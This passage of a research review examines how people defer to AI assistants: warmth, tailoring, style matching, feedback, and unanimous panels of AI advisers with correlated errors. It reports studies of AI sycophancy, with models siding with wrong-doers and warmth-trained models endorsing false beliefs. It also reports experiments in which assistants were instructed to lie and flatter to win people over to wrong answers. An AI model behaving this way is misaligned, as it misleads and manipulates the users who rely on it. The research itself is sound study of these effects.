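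Yazan and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Everyone read the experts' assessment first and heard the assistant last, and only the assistant could answer questions. No group heard the assistant's objections from a person or read them as text, and no group reconsidered the budget without objections. People may have changed their minds because they had now heard opposing arguments. The budget had no correct size, so these changes of mind also can't count as over-reliance.

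### Why the plain assistant did best

One possible explanation is what psychologists call dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. Tailored answers averaged about 119 words and untailored ones about 98, and the additional words weren't about the budget. When Yazan and colleagues accounted for length, the effect of tailoring alone was no longer significant. The effect of warmth alone stayed the same, as expected, because warm answers weren't longer than neutral ones.

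Answer length can't explain the whole pattern, because tailoring added 21 words to both warm and neutral answers but made only the neutral assistant less persuasive. Since tailoring also caused the extra length, no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects. An experiment could separate them better by keeping answers the same length across all four assistants. Warmth and tailoring also made answers easier to read, and adjusting for readability removed their separate effects but not their interaction.

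Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, and that emojis or praise looked unprofessional or revealed an intention to persuade. This would fit the credibility explanation, but they have no direct evidence for it, because they measured "competent trust" by asking whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and had integrity, not whether it knew about flood barriers. They also note that the neutral assistant was already fairly friendly. Current language models usually are, which leaves little room for extra warmth to make a difference.

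Research on political persuasion has also produced mixed results for tailoring. According to Yazan and colleagues, one experiment found that GPT-4 persuaded people better than human opponents did when it knew personal details about them, while a study of 77,000 people found tailoring ineffective. In another series of experiments, tailoring seemed the most effective strategy, but when the researchers added a group that received untailored messages, the difference was not significant. Tailoring may matter more when it changes the reasons an assistant gives. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks.

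People who rated themselves as more familiar with seven AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", were more likely to follow the assistant in the flood decision, although they trusted it slightly less. Other research suggests the opposite. Participants with self-reported AI knowledge changed fewer answers in Schreuter and colleagues' quiz, and Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who did worse on objective tests of AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Knowing the terms may make people confident that they can judge an assistant's arguments, whether or not they can.

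### Warmth and "we" in moral dilemmas

Oleksa's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University compared warmth with another way of creating closeness, where the chatbot said "we" and "us" as if it and the user faced the problem together. The 108 participants considered four dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her mentor for misstating expenses. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot and answered again.

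The chatbot, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, normally recommended a position about 15 or 20 points from the participant's own, in a direction fixed for each dilemma. It could not go past the ends of the scale, so it sometimes recommended the participant's own first answer. Replies stayed under 80 words. The model wrote its arguments live, so only the recommendation was constant. The neutral version never used "I" or "you".

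| Version | Participants | Weight of advice | Perceived warmth (out of 7) | Perceived togetherness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37 | 0.19 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Warm | 37 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "We" | 34 | 0.14 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The differences in weight of advice were not significant. The last two columns show that participants didn't perceive the warm chatbot as warmer or feel more togetherness with the one that said "we", even though it used the word about twice in every 100 words and the neutral version almost never did. Oleksa therefore tested what happens when a designer changes a chatbot's instructions, not what happens when users feel closer to it. The sample was too small to settle even that, because the 95% interval for the gap between warm and neutral runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.21, which includes both no effect and a doubling of the chatbot's influence.

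Among the 53 participants with lower initial confidence, the weight of advice was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one (p = .031). Among more confident participants, it was almost the same with both. Oleksa found this after the fact and made about 16 such comparisons. Even if warmth had no effect on anyone, 16 independent comparisons would produce at least one result with p below .05 more than half the time. The overall advantage of warmth also came mostly from the accountant dilemma, where Oleksa had to drop 33 of the 108 participants because their first answer matched the advice.

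The idea is still worth testing, because tone could plausibly matter most when people have little other information. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which warmth nudged people towards an AI's answers mainly when uncertainty was high. A better test would deliberately make some participants uncertain, for example with harder questions, and specify the comparison in advance.

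The warm chatbot got people to send more messages, typically three compared with one for each of the other versions, but those who talked longer did not follow its advice more. Designers who judge a friendly tone by conversation length would therefore consider this one successful without learning whether it influenced decisions.

Holding a position too firmly may affect conformity more than tone does. In a pilot with 12 people, the chatbot never changed its recommendation, and participants moved away from it in about 27% of cases. Several called the chatbot stubborn, and one said, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too". Oleksa then allowed the chatbot to concede up to five points when someone raised a new consideration. Without a comparison group, the pilot can't show that stubbornness caused the resistance, but the participants' explanation is plausible and suggests that a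 chatbot can trigger a social response that lowers conformity.

### Matching the user's style

People tend to like others who talk as they do, so an assistant that copies a user's style might be more persuasive. In another Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, Buckley McMahon (2026) tested this with 20 people. Each had six short debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which took the opposite side on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". In three debates the model copied the participant's vocabulary, pronouns and sentence structure, and in the other three it avoided them.

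Participants moved an average of 5.7 points out of 100 towards the matching agent and 7.2 towards the mismatched one, a difference that wasn't significant (p = .97). They rated the matching agent slightly higher for trust (3.1 out of five, against 2.8), but this difference wasn't significant either. With so few participants, only a very large effect would have shown up.

The two agents also differed in ways other than their similarity to participants. To make the mismatched agent sound natural, Buckley McMahon let it adopt the persona of an analyst or a policy adviser, which made it sound more expert. The matching agent had to reuse participants' own words, which left it less freedom to make new arguments. Under the credibility explanation, both differences would favour the mismatched agent and could hide a benefit of similarity. Participants found the matching agent's arguments easier to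 understand and its conversations less demanding. These were the only significant differences among about a dozen questionnaire items, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Some copying may even put people off. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Basoah and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model that used the dialect of their own social group. Unlike a friend who speaks that way, the model isn't a member of the group. It might therefore seem to be imitating the group, and people would not identify with it because the similarity is superficial.

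### Agreement and flattery

Telling users that they are right is a more consequential form of flattery than praising their questions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested. In one test, they used 2,000 internet forum posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

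The researchers then tested the effects of agreement and friendliness separately. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read an AI response that told them they were either right or wrong. Each response had a standard version and a version with the same content in the tone of a close friend. People who read that they were right rated their behaviour 2.0 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read that they were wrong. The friendly tone made no difference to these ratings.

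In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had instructed either to justify or to condemn their behaviour. The gap between the two groups was 1.0 points, and people who had talked to the agreeable model were less willing to apologise or make amends. People moved towards whichever verdict they got. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so the gap combines the effects of approval and disapproval, and it's unclear which was larger.

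Agreement also increased trust. Participants rated the sycophantic model 6% to 8% higher for capability and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity. They were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They didn't seem to recognise the flattery, since they described both models as objective or fair about equally often.

The friendly tone raised moral trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the model told people they were wrong, but the estimates imply no such benefit when it told them they were right. A warm manner may therefore soften the bad news when an assistant contradicts its user, which matters for conformity, but it did not make people accept the criticism more.

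Cheng and colleagues did not test whether trust earned through agreement makes people defer later, when the assistant disagrees with them. That effect is plausible, but flattery in Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations was not associated with larger shifts in opinion.

### When warmth makes the answers worse

The experiments so far changed how an assistant's advice sounded while keeping its substance roughly constant, but in a real model the two may change together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained language models to respond more warmly and found that they became less accurate and more sycophantic. The 2026 version in *Nature* has a more cautious title, in which such training "can" have these effects.

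The training used rewritten responses. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, informal language and an inclusive "we", and required every factual detail to stay the same and the length to remain similar. The loss of accuracy is more surprising because the training was meant to change only the tone. A possible reason is that people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate mistaken beliefs.

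This warmth differed from that in the flood experiment. The instructions banned emojis and nearly all greetings, which were the main signs of warmth in Yazan and colleagues' assistant. Yazan and colleagues also used a prompt to make their assistant warm and supplied its arguments themselves, so it had little opportunity to become less accurate. Their results therefore don't show that a model trained to be warm would be harmless.

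Conformity does more harm when the assistant is less accurate, even if people conform no more than before. Suppose a user answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 60 right on her own. She then switches to the assistant's answer in half of the cases where they disagree, regardless of who is right. If the assistant's errors are independent of hers, her results depend on its accuracy as follows. The accuracy figures are only illustrative.

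| | Assistant right 90% of the time | Assistant right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the user is right | 6 | 12 |
| Right answers she gives up | 3 | 6 |
| Disagreements in which the assistant is right | 36 | 32 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 18 | 16 |
| Final score | 75 | 70 |

Her switch rate, RAIR and RSR are all 0.5 in both columns, but she gives up twice as many right answers to the less accurate assistant. An experiment that gave warm and neutral assistants the same scripted advice would show no effect of warmth on her behaviour and would not detect this harm.

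Sycophancy also does harm that none of these measures would capture. If the assistant endorses a wrong answer that the user already holds, the two don't disagree, so the case isn't counted in the switch rate or RAIR. Suppose a user accepts half of the corrections an assistant offers. If the assistant endorsed ten more of her wrong answers instead of correcting them, she would keep five wrong answers that she would otherwise have changed, and she would be more certain of all ten.

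## Whether people learn to stop following a wrong assistant

People who drop a right answer to follow an assistant may be more careful next time if they find out that it misled them. Players in the card game with robots did find out, and many of those who had been misled stopped following the robots. Schreuter and colleagues' quiz players did not find out during the game, and many people who ask an assistant about something they don't know don't find out either.

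Jones and colleagues studied the effect of feedback in four preregistered experiments. People adjusted to an assistant's accuracy when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

### How the assistant got its track record

Many of the 30 questions that participants first answered alone had counterintuitive answers. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and places it in the pool. The level falls, but only 19% of the students in a pretest got this right.

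Each participant then discussed five questions with the assistant, and the first four gave it a track record. In the first two experiments, these four were the two questions the participant had most confidently answered right and the two they had most confidently answered wrong, with an average confidence above 90%. The assistant agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on the other two. A helpful assistant was right on all four, so it supported the participant's right answers and opposed the wrong ones. An unhelpful assistant was wrong on all four and did the reverse, and a mixed one was right on two. The fifth question was the test, and the assistant always argued against the participant's answer to it.

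In three of the experiments, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It had instructions to win people over to the assigned answer, build rapport, keep a casual tone and lie if that helped. Participants knew it as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers.

### Four errors, with and without feedback

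The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. Both experiments ended with a question the student felt very unsure about, with average confidence just over 20%. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to that question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
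|---|---|---|
| Four right | 95% | 90% |
| Two right | 80% | 88% |
| None right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the difference between the best and worst records was statistically significant, and the two smaller differences fell just short of significance. The record made no difference without feedback.

Even the 61% is high, since by the chance formula, students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time on their own. When the unhelpful assistant disagreed with students, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Its success rate rose again on the final question, most likely because students had much less confidence in their own answers there, so the distrust they had learned on questions they felt sure about protected them less.

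The conversations did not make students more accurate. In the first experiment, 51% of students answered the final question correctly before the conversation and 47% did after it. The assistant was right on about half of these questions, so students could have improved only by telling its good arguments from its bad ones.

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them might have differed in motivation or attitudes to AI. The third experiment dealt with this by randomly assigning people to feedback.

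### Giving up answers they were sure of

The third experiment, with 420 students, was also a harder test for the assistant. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the groups had conversations with the assistant, while the others saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was supposedly correct. Because the students had started with the right answer, every switch in the next table is over-reliance, and subtracting each figure from 100% gives RSR.

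| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback again had an effect. Without feedback, the assistant with the bad record did slightly better in conversation than the one with the good record, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People this confident should switch answers less than 3% of the time on their own, so the assistant caused nearly all of these changes.

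However, feedback did not reduce over-reliance overall. Averaged over the good and bad records, students in conversations gave up their right answer about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without. Feedback protected students whose assistant had been wrong, but it made the others more likely to follow a good assistant's first mistake. Their choice was defensible, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Anyone who knew this about herself would do well to trust an assistant with a perfect record over her own certainty, but the researchers had deliberately picked a question on which doing so led to the wrong answer.

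Conversations persuaded students 42% of the time, compared with 17% for hints. But an assistant's good record helped about as much with hints as with conversations, at least on the main measure. Jones and colleagues think that students may only have learned whether the assistant's answer was a good clue, without coming to trust it specially through talking. If identification were the main reason for following an assistant, a good record should have helped more in conversation, where people had a chance to build rapport.

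The advantage of conversation over hints has several possible causes. Unlike the hints, the conversations contained arguments and had a friendly, casual style. The researchers also introduced the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", which might make people cautious. Testing a written argument in a neutral tone would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the style.

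### People as advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults in the United States got advice in a text chat from either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The researchers did not tell them which. Everyone received feedback, and advisers had been right on either two or all four of the questions before the final one. Average confidence was about 90% throughout, so people were no easier or harder to influence on the final question than on the others.

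Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the person and the adviser agreed from the start, so they are not switch rates. When GPT-5 or the human adviser disagreed with the person in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%, so GPT-5 had its advantage before it had any track record.

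| Adviser's record | GPT-5, final question | Human adviser, final question |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 90% | 51% |
| Two right | 55% | 45% |

A perfect record made GPT-5 much more persuasive but barely helped human advisers persuade anyone. One reason may be that the human advisers were other quiz takers, not experts. The researchers assigned them an answer to defend, and about half the time it contradicted their own. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One false statement was that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. An adviser who gives a bad reason for a right answer earns less credit, even after feedback confirms the answer. The experiment shows that a language model persuades people better than a random fellow participant does, but an informed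 friend or a teacher would be a tougher comparison.

Participants followed GPT-5 even when they identified it as an AI. Asked afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to it correctly said that their adviser was an AI, and it had persuaded 69% of them. Its long messages may have helped them tell, since it replied about as quickly as people did but wrote four times as much. It persuaded 89% of the participants who took it for a human, but there were only nine of them, so each accounts for 11 percentage points.

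Participants with a human adviser allow a larger comparison. They could not tell what they were talking to, and 53% guessed that it was an AI. Those who guessed AI and those who didn't followed the adviser about equally often (51% and 47%). With about 60 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 18 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of seeming human. Participants also formed these beliefs themselves, perhaps partly from how good the advice was.

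Everyone in this experiment had feedback, so the only evidence on what happens without it comes from psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. Other adults may be more or less suspicious of an assistant they can't check.

### Trust that starts high

People followed the assistant readily from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer more as it built a good record. In the fourth experiment, errors clearly reduced persuasion, but a good record did not significantly raise it above its starting level in the planned analysis. The researchers conclude that trust in language models tends to be lost rather than gained.

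Research on human advisers found a similar asymmetry. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

A high starting point is enough to produce this asymmetry. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how someone should revise an estimate of an AI's accuracy:

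expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + right answers) ÷ (S + right answers + wrong answers)

Here p₀ is the accuracy the user expected beforehand, and S is the number of observed answers that expectation counts for. A user might expect an assistant to be right 90% of the time and hold that view as firmly as if she had checked ten answers. Four right answers would then raise her estimate to 13 ÷ 14, or 93%, while four wrong ones would lower it to 9 ÷ 14, or 64%.

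She loses 26 points in one case and gains only 3 in the other. After four errors, she would also still have reason to follow the assistant on a question about which she is only 60% sure. The students in the first experiment were in a similar position, since their confidence of 21% corresponds to a 60% chance of being right if they otherwise guess. They may have been willing to follow an assistant that had just failed four times because of good experiences with other assistants. But an assistant that is right 90% of the time would get four independent questions in a row wrong only once in 10,000 cases, so the four errors should have made students suspect that this one was different.

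"Lost rather than gained" is also a little too strong. In the third experiment, the assistant's success rate was 67% when students saw confirmation that it had been right four times, compared with 38% for an equally good assistant whose record they couldn't see. The planned analysis in the fourth experiment compared the final question somewhat unfairly with the first conversation, where the assistant had more often argued for a true answer. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added later, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. That evidence is tentative because the effect was only marginal in another version of the analysis.

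Feedback does not always visibly change people's minds either. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people made 30 decisions each with an AI's help, learned each time whether it had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change after 67% of the decisions, though larger surprises were more likely to change it. When it did change, it moved on average almost as far as the formula predicts. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because their belief may have shifted slightly or they may just habitually give round figures. But averages can make people look like slow, steady learners when they actually revise their estimates rarely and by a lot.

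### Errors that people notice without acting on them

People in the experiments without feedback could still sometimes recognize false claims. In the third experiment's conversations about the first four questions, students who initially disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. With bare hints, they switched to true answers no more often than to false ones (25% against 32%). False answers are apparently easier to reject when the assistant has to argue for them.

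This advantage for the truth depended on how confident people were. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with language models in which the assistant's record was unrelated to whether its answer was true. They estimated that true answers had an advantage over false ones of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Most of this increase came from people who had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the assistant's estimated success against them fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

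People who are confident and right probably know something they can check an argument against. People who are unsure have little to check it against, and they are also the most likely to ask an assistant.

In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, and did worst with false answers they had not believed themselves. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a smaller gap that fell just short of significance. A skilled persuader may be able to defend a false answer almost as well as a true one, but the experiment could not establish that the advantage of true answers differed between human advisers and GPT-5.

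Students without feedback rejected many false claims but still trusted the assistant on the final question. Similarly, students in the second experiment thought the unhelpful assistant had said wrong things more often than the helpful one, with averages of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but they followed both equally.

In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had adopted its final answer. This example is less convincing because students gave the rating after feedback on that answer, and some had just learned that it was also wrong.

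Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but may need someone else to confirm the assistant's error before they conclude that it is unreliable. Even after feedback, students who had seen the assistant fail repeatedly were unsure why. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the assistant had been instructed to argue for the wrong answers.

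### Flattery, concessions and effort

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the assistant disagreed with people, it was more likely to persuade them if it flattered them. After controlling for other tactics, the odds of success were 1.8 times as high with flattery, which would raise a success rate of 70% to about 81%. But an assistant might also compliment people because they are already changing their minds. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the assistant's opening message and controlled for what the person had written before it. Flattery still predicted success, and no other tactic did.

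This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned compliments at random. Frantzi and colleagues found no such link. Flattery was not essential to persuasion either. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The assistant was instructed never to change its answer, but it gave in during 4% of conversations with a language model, almost always when its assigned answer was false. When it gave in, its success in disagreements dropped from 71% to 8%. Nearly half of these concessions came from one question, which asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and an assistant that had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of its conversations.

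GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, perhaps because it follows instructions more strictly, although the researchers had also dropped the questions that caused most concessions. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to defend errors, so a user who objects may get a correction that these participants didn't get. But an assistant that is actually mistaken won't always recognise a valid objection.

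People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade, but a typical difference in this trait (one standard deviation) changed the success rate of persuasion by only about 4 percentage points. People who reported more knowledge of physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers in those fields but were no better at resisting the assistant.

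### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

Earlier experiments had led Jones and colleagues to predict that people could detect a bad assistant without feedback. According to Jones and colleagues, participants in one study by Yaniv and Kleinberger estimated the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, and one who gives a range of 900 years is admitting ignorance. An assistant choosing between two options can't give such absurd answers, and a fluent explanation can make the wrong option sound reasonable.

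Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, removed these clues and still found that people could learn. Their 46 participants judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers, with photographs and recorded human voices, then gave their opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. Half of the participants were never told who was right on individual trials, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. These participants also rated the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy, though this difference was not statistically significant. The advisers' accuracy thus affected behaviour more clearly than ratings, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found.

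Participants could learn because accurate advisers agree with them more often. If a person is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two options

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Participants in the dot task were right about 71% of the time, so they would agree with the better advisers on 63% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also give more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer, which makes agreement more informative. The difference in agreement rates is still small, and participants had about 100 trials with each adviser to notice it.

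This signal was missing from the first four conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The researchers had selected two right and two wrong answers for each person, so a was 0.5 and the agreement rate was 50% whatever the value of b. Students were sure of all four answers, so weighting by confidence would not have helped them much. Every assistant agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prevented the kind of learning seen in the dot task.

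Their results therefore apply better to subjects in which confidence is a bad guide to accuracy, as it was for these 30 questions, and do not show that people can never judge an assistant without feedback. Someone who asks about her own profession is usually right when she feels certain, and a poor assistant would soon contradict her on things she knows. She would also have many more than four conversations in which to notice.

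People use agreement to judge machines. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people to predict whether speed-dating participants wanted to see their date again. In 20 cases where people generally felt sure, the model agreed with the majority view 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Those who saw more agreement relied on the model more in the next ten cases. In another experiment, once people learned how accurate the model had been overall, its accuracy mattered to them more than its agreement.

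Agreement misleads people when an adviser shares their errors or says what they want to hear. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, who chose between two computer-generated advisers they had already encountered. Without feedback, participants could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also tended to choose advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, participants with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while preferences varied widely among those without it. This tendency would lead users to choose a sycophantic assistant that endorses their mistakes, because the assistant looks accurate to users who never learn the correct answers.

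## When several AI advisers agree

A user who can't look up the right answer can ask several AI assistants, and if they all agree, following their answer seems safer. Trusting agreement among people is often reasonable, because people who have learned different things tend to make different mistakes. But AI assistants may run on the same model or have learned from much the same data, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

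A company can also easily create a unanimous panel by running one model under three names, without the briefing and rehearsal that Asch's confederates needed. Users may have no way of telling that the advisers are the same model.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose three advisers each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, and a user goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

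0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the advisers are copies that always answer alike, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than one adviser. If errors always occurred in exactly two advisers at once, the majority would be right only 55% of the time, less often than one adviser.

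The difference between independent advisers and copies of one adviser is largest when the panel is unanimous. Three independent advisers agree on 37% of questions, and on those they are right 92.7% of the time (0.343 ÷ 0.370). Copies agree on every question but are right only 70% of the time. When the independent advisers split two to one, the majority is also right 70% of the time, because the dissenter cancels out one of the majority's two votes.

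Models from different companies are only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so a panel of more accurate assistants won't necessarily be more independent.

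Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

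effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is their average correlation. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more equally correlated models could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. But even on the sentences that people found clear, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes.

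Consulting AI models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used models' internal activity to infer which claims they treated as true. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models still treated the same false claim as true about as often (8.9% against 9.8%). In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8%.

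Asking the same assistant again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to difficult science questions, including 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. Participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site each made 50 predictions on a single topic. Some predicted incomes, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. In the main part of the experiment, 260 people had one, three or five AI advisers, whose predictions appeared one after another. Each combination of topic and panel size had about 30 people.

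The advisers were not chatbots but decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on random parts of one dataset, kept those with the required 70% accuracy, and had GPT-4o put the main reasons for each tree's prediction into words. The trees differed more than copies of one assistant would, but their training data came from the same source.

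Participants predicted income and dating more accurately with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy for income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy for dating rose from 64% to 68%. For reoffending, panel size made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any topic, although the difference for dating was close to significant (p = .064). The extra two advisers brought no visible benefit over three, but the groups were too small to show that five are worse. The gain for dating was modest, because participants would have got 70% right by always copying a single adviser.

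The number of advisers also had little effect on how often people gave up their own answer, and none of the differences between panel sizes is significant. The table shows the switch rates. For panels, these count only switches to the majority's answer.

| Topic | One adviser | Three advisers | Five advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dating | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

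### Unanimity and dissent

Whether the advisers agreed with each other mattered far more, as it did in Asch's experiments. With three advisers, the results were as follows.

| Topic and vote | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 3 to 0 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Income, 2 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending, 3 to 0 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Reoffending, 2 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
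| Dating, 3 to 0 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Dating, 2 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

One dissenting adviser roughly halved the rate at which people switched to the majority's answer and made them much more likely to keep a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore recommend showing minority views to users. But RAIR also fell, meaning that people rejected more good advice. In the income task, participants switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90% of the time when the panel was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. With a dissenter, they switched to the majority's answer 46% and 40% of the time. Dissent made people follow the majority less often but didn't help them tell when it was wrong. When participants initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was 57% with a unanimous panel and 51% with a divided one.

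The dissenter may not fully explain the lower switch rates. The researchers didn't assign the votes, so whether the trees agreed depended on the profile, and they probably agreed more often on the clearer profiles. A participant who contradicted all three advisers on an easy case might have noticed the mistake on a second look anyway, and the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice. The RSR figures for unanimous panels are also uncertain, because they cover only cases where every adviser was wrong and the participant was right.

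With five advisers, the switch rate fell further as the vote got closer.

| Topic | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, switch rate | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Income, RSR | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending, switch rate | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Reoffending, RSR | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Dating, switch rate | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Dating, RSR | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

A lone dissenter significantly lowered the switch rate for reoffending and dating but not for income, where people trusted the advisers most. After a vote of 3 to 2, final answers were no more accurate than first answers on any topic. Participants also became less confident. For income, their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, but it rose after a unanimous vote.

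Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. The switch rates offer some support, since people followed a 3 to 2 majority less often than they followed a single adviser. If the advisers' errors were independent, a 3 to 2 majority would be as strong evidence as one adviser's answer, because the two dissenters cancel two of the three majority votes. However, the trees probably split on the hardest profiles, where each of them was right less than 70% of the time. Some of the reluctance to follow a narrow majority may therefore have been good judgement.

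### Faces, names and a conversational tone

Another 88 people worked with three advisers that had names, photographs of human faces and a conversational writing style. The table compares their switch rates with those of participants who had three plain advisers.

| Topic | Plain advisers | Humanlike advisers |
|---|---|---|
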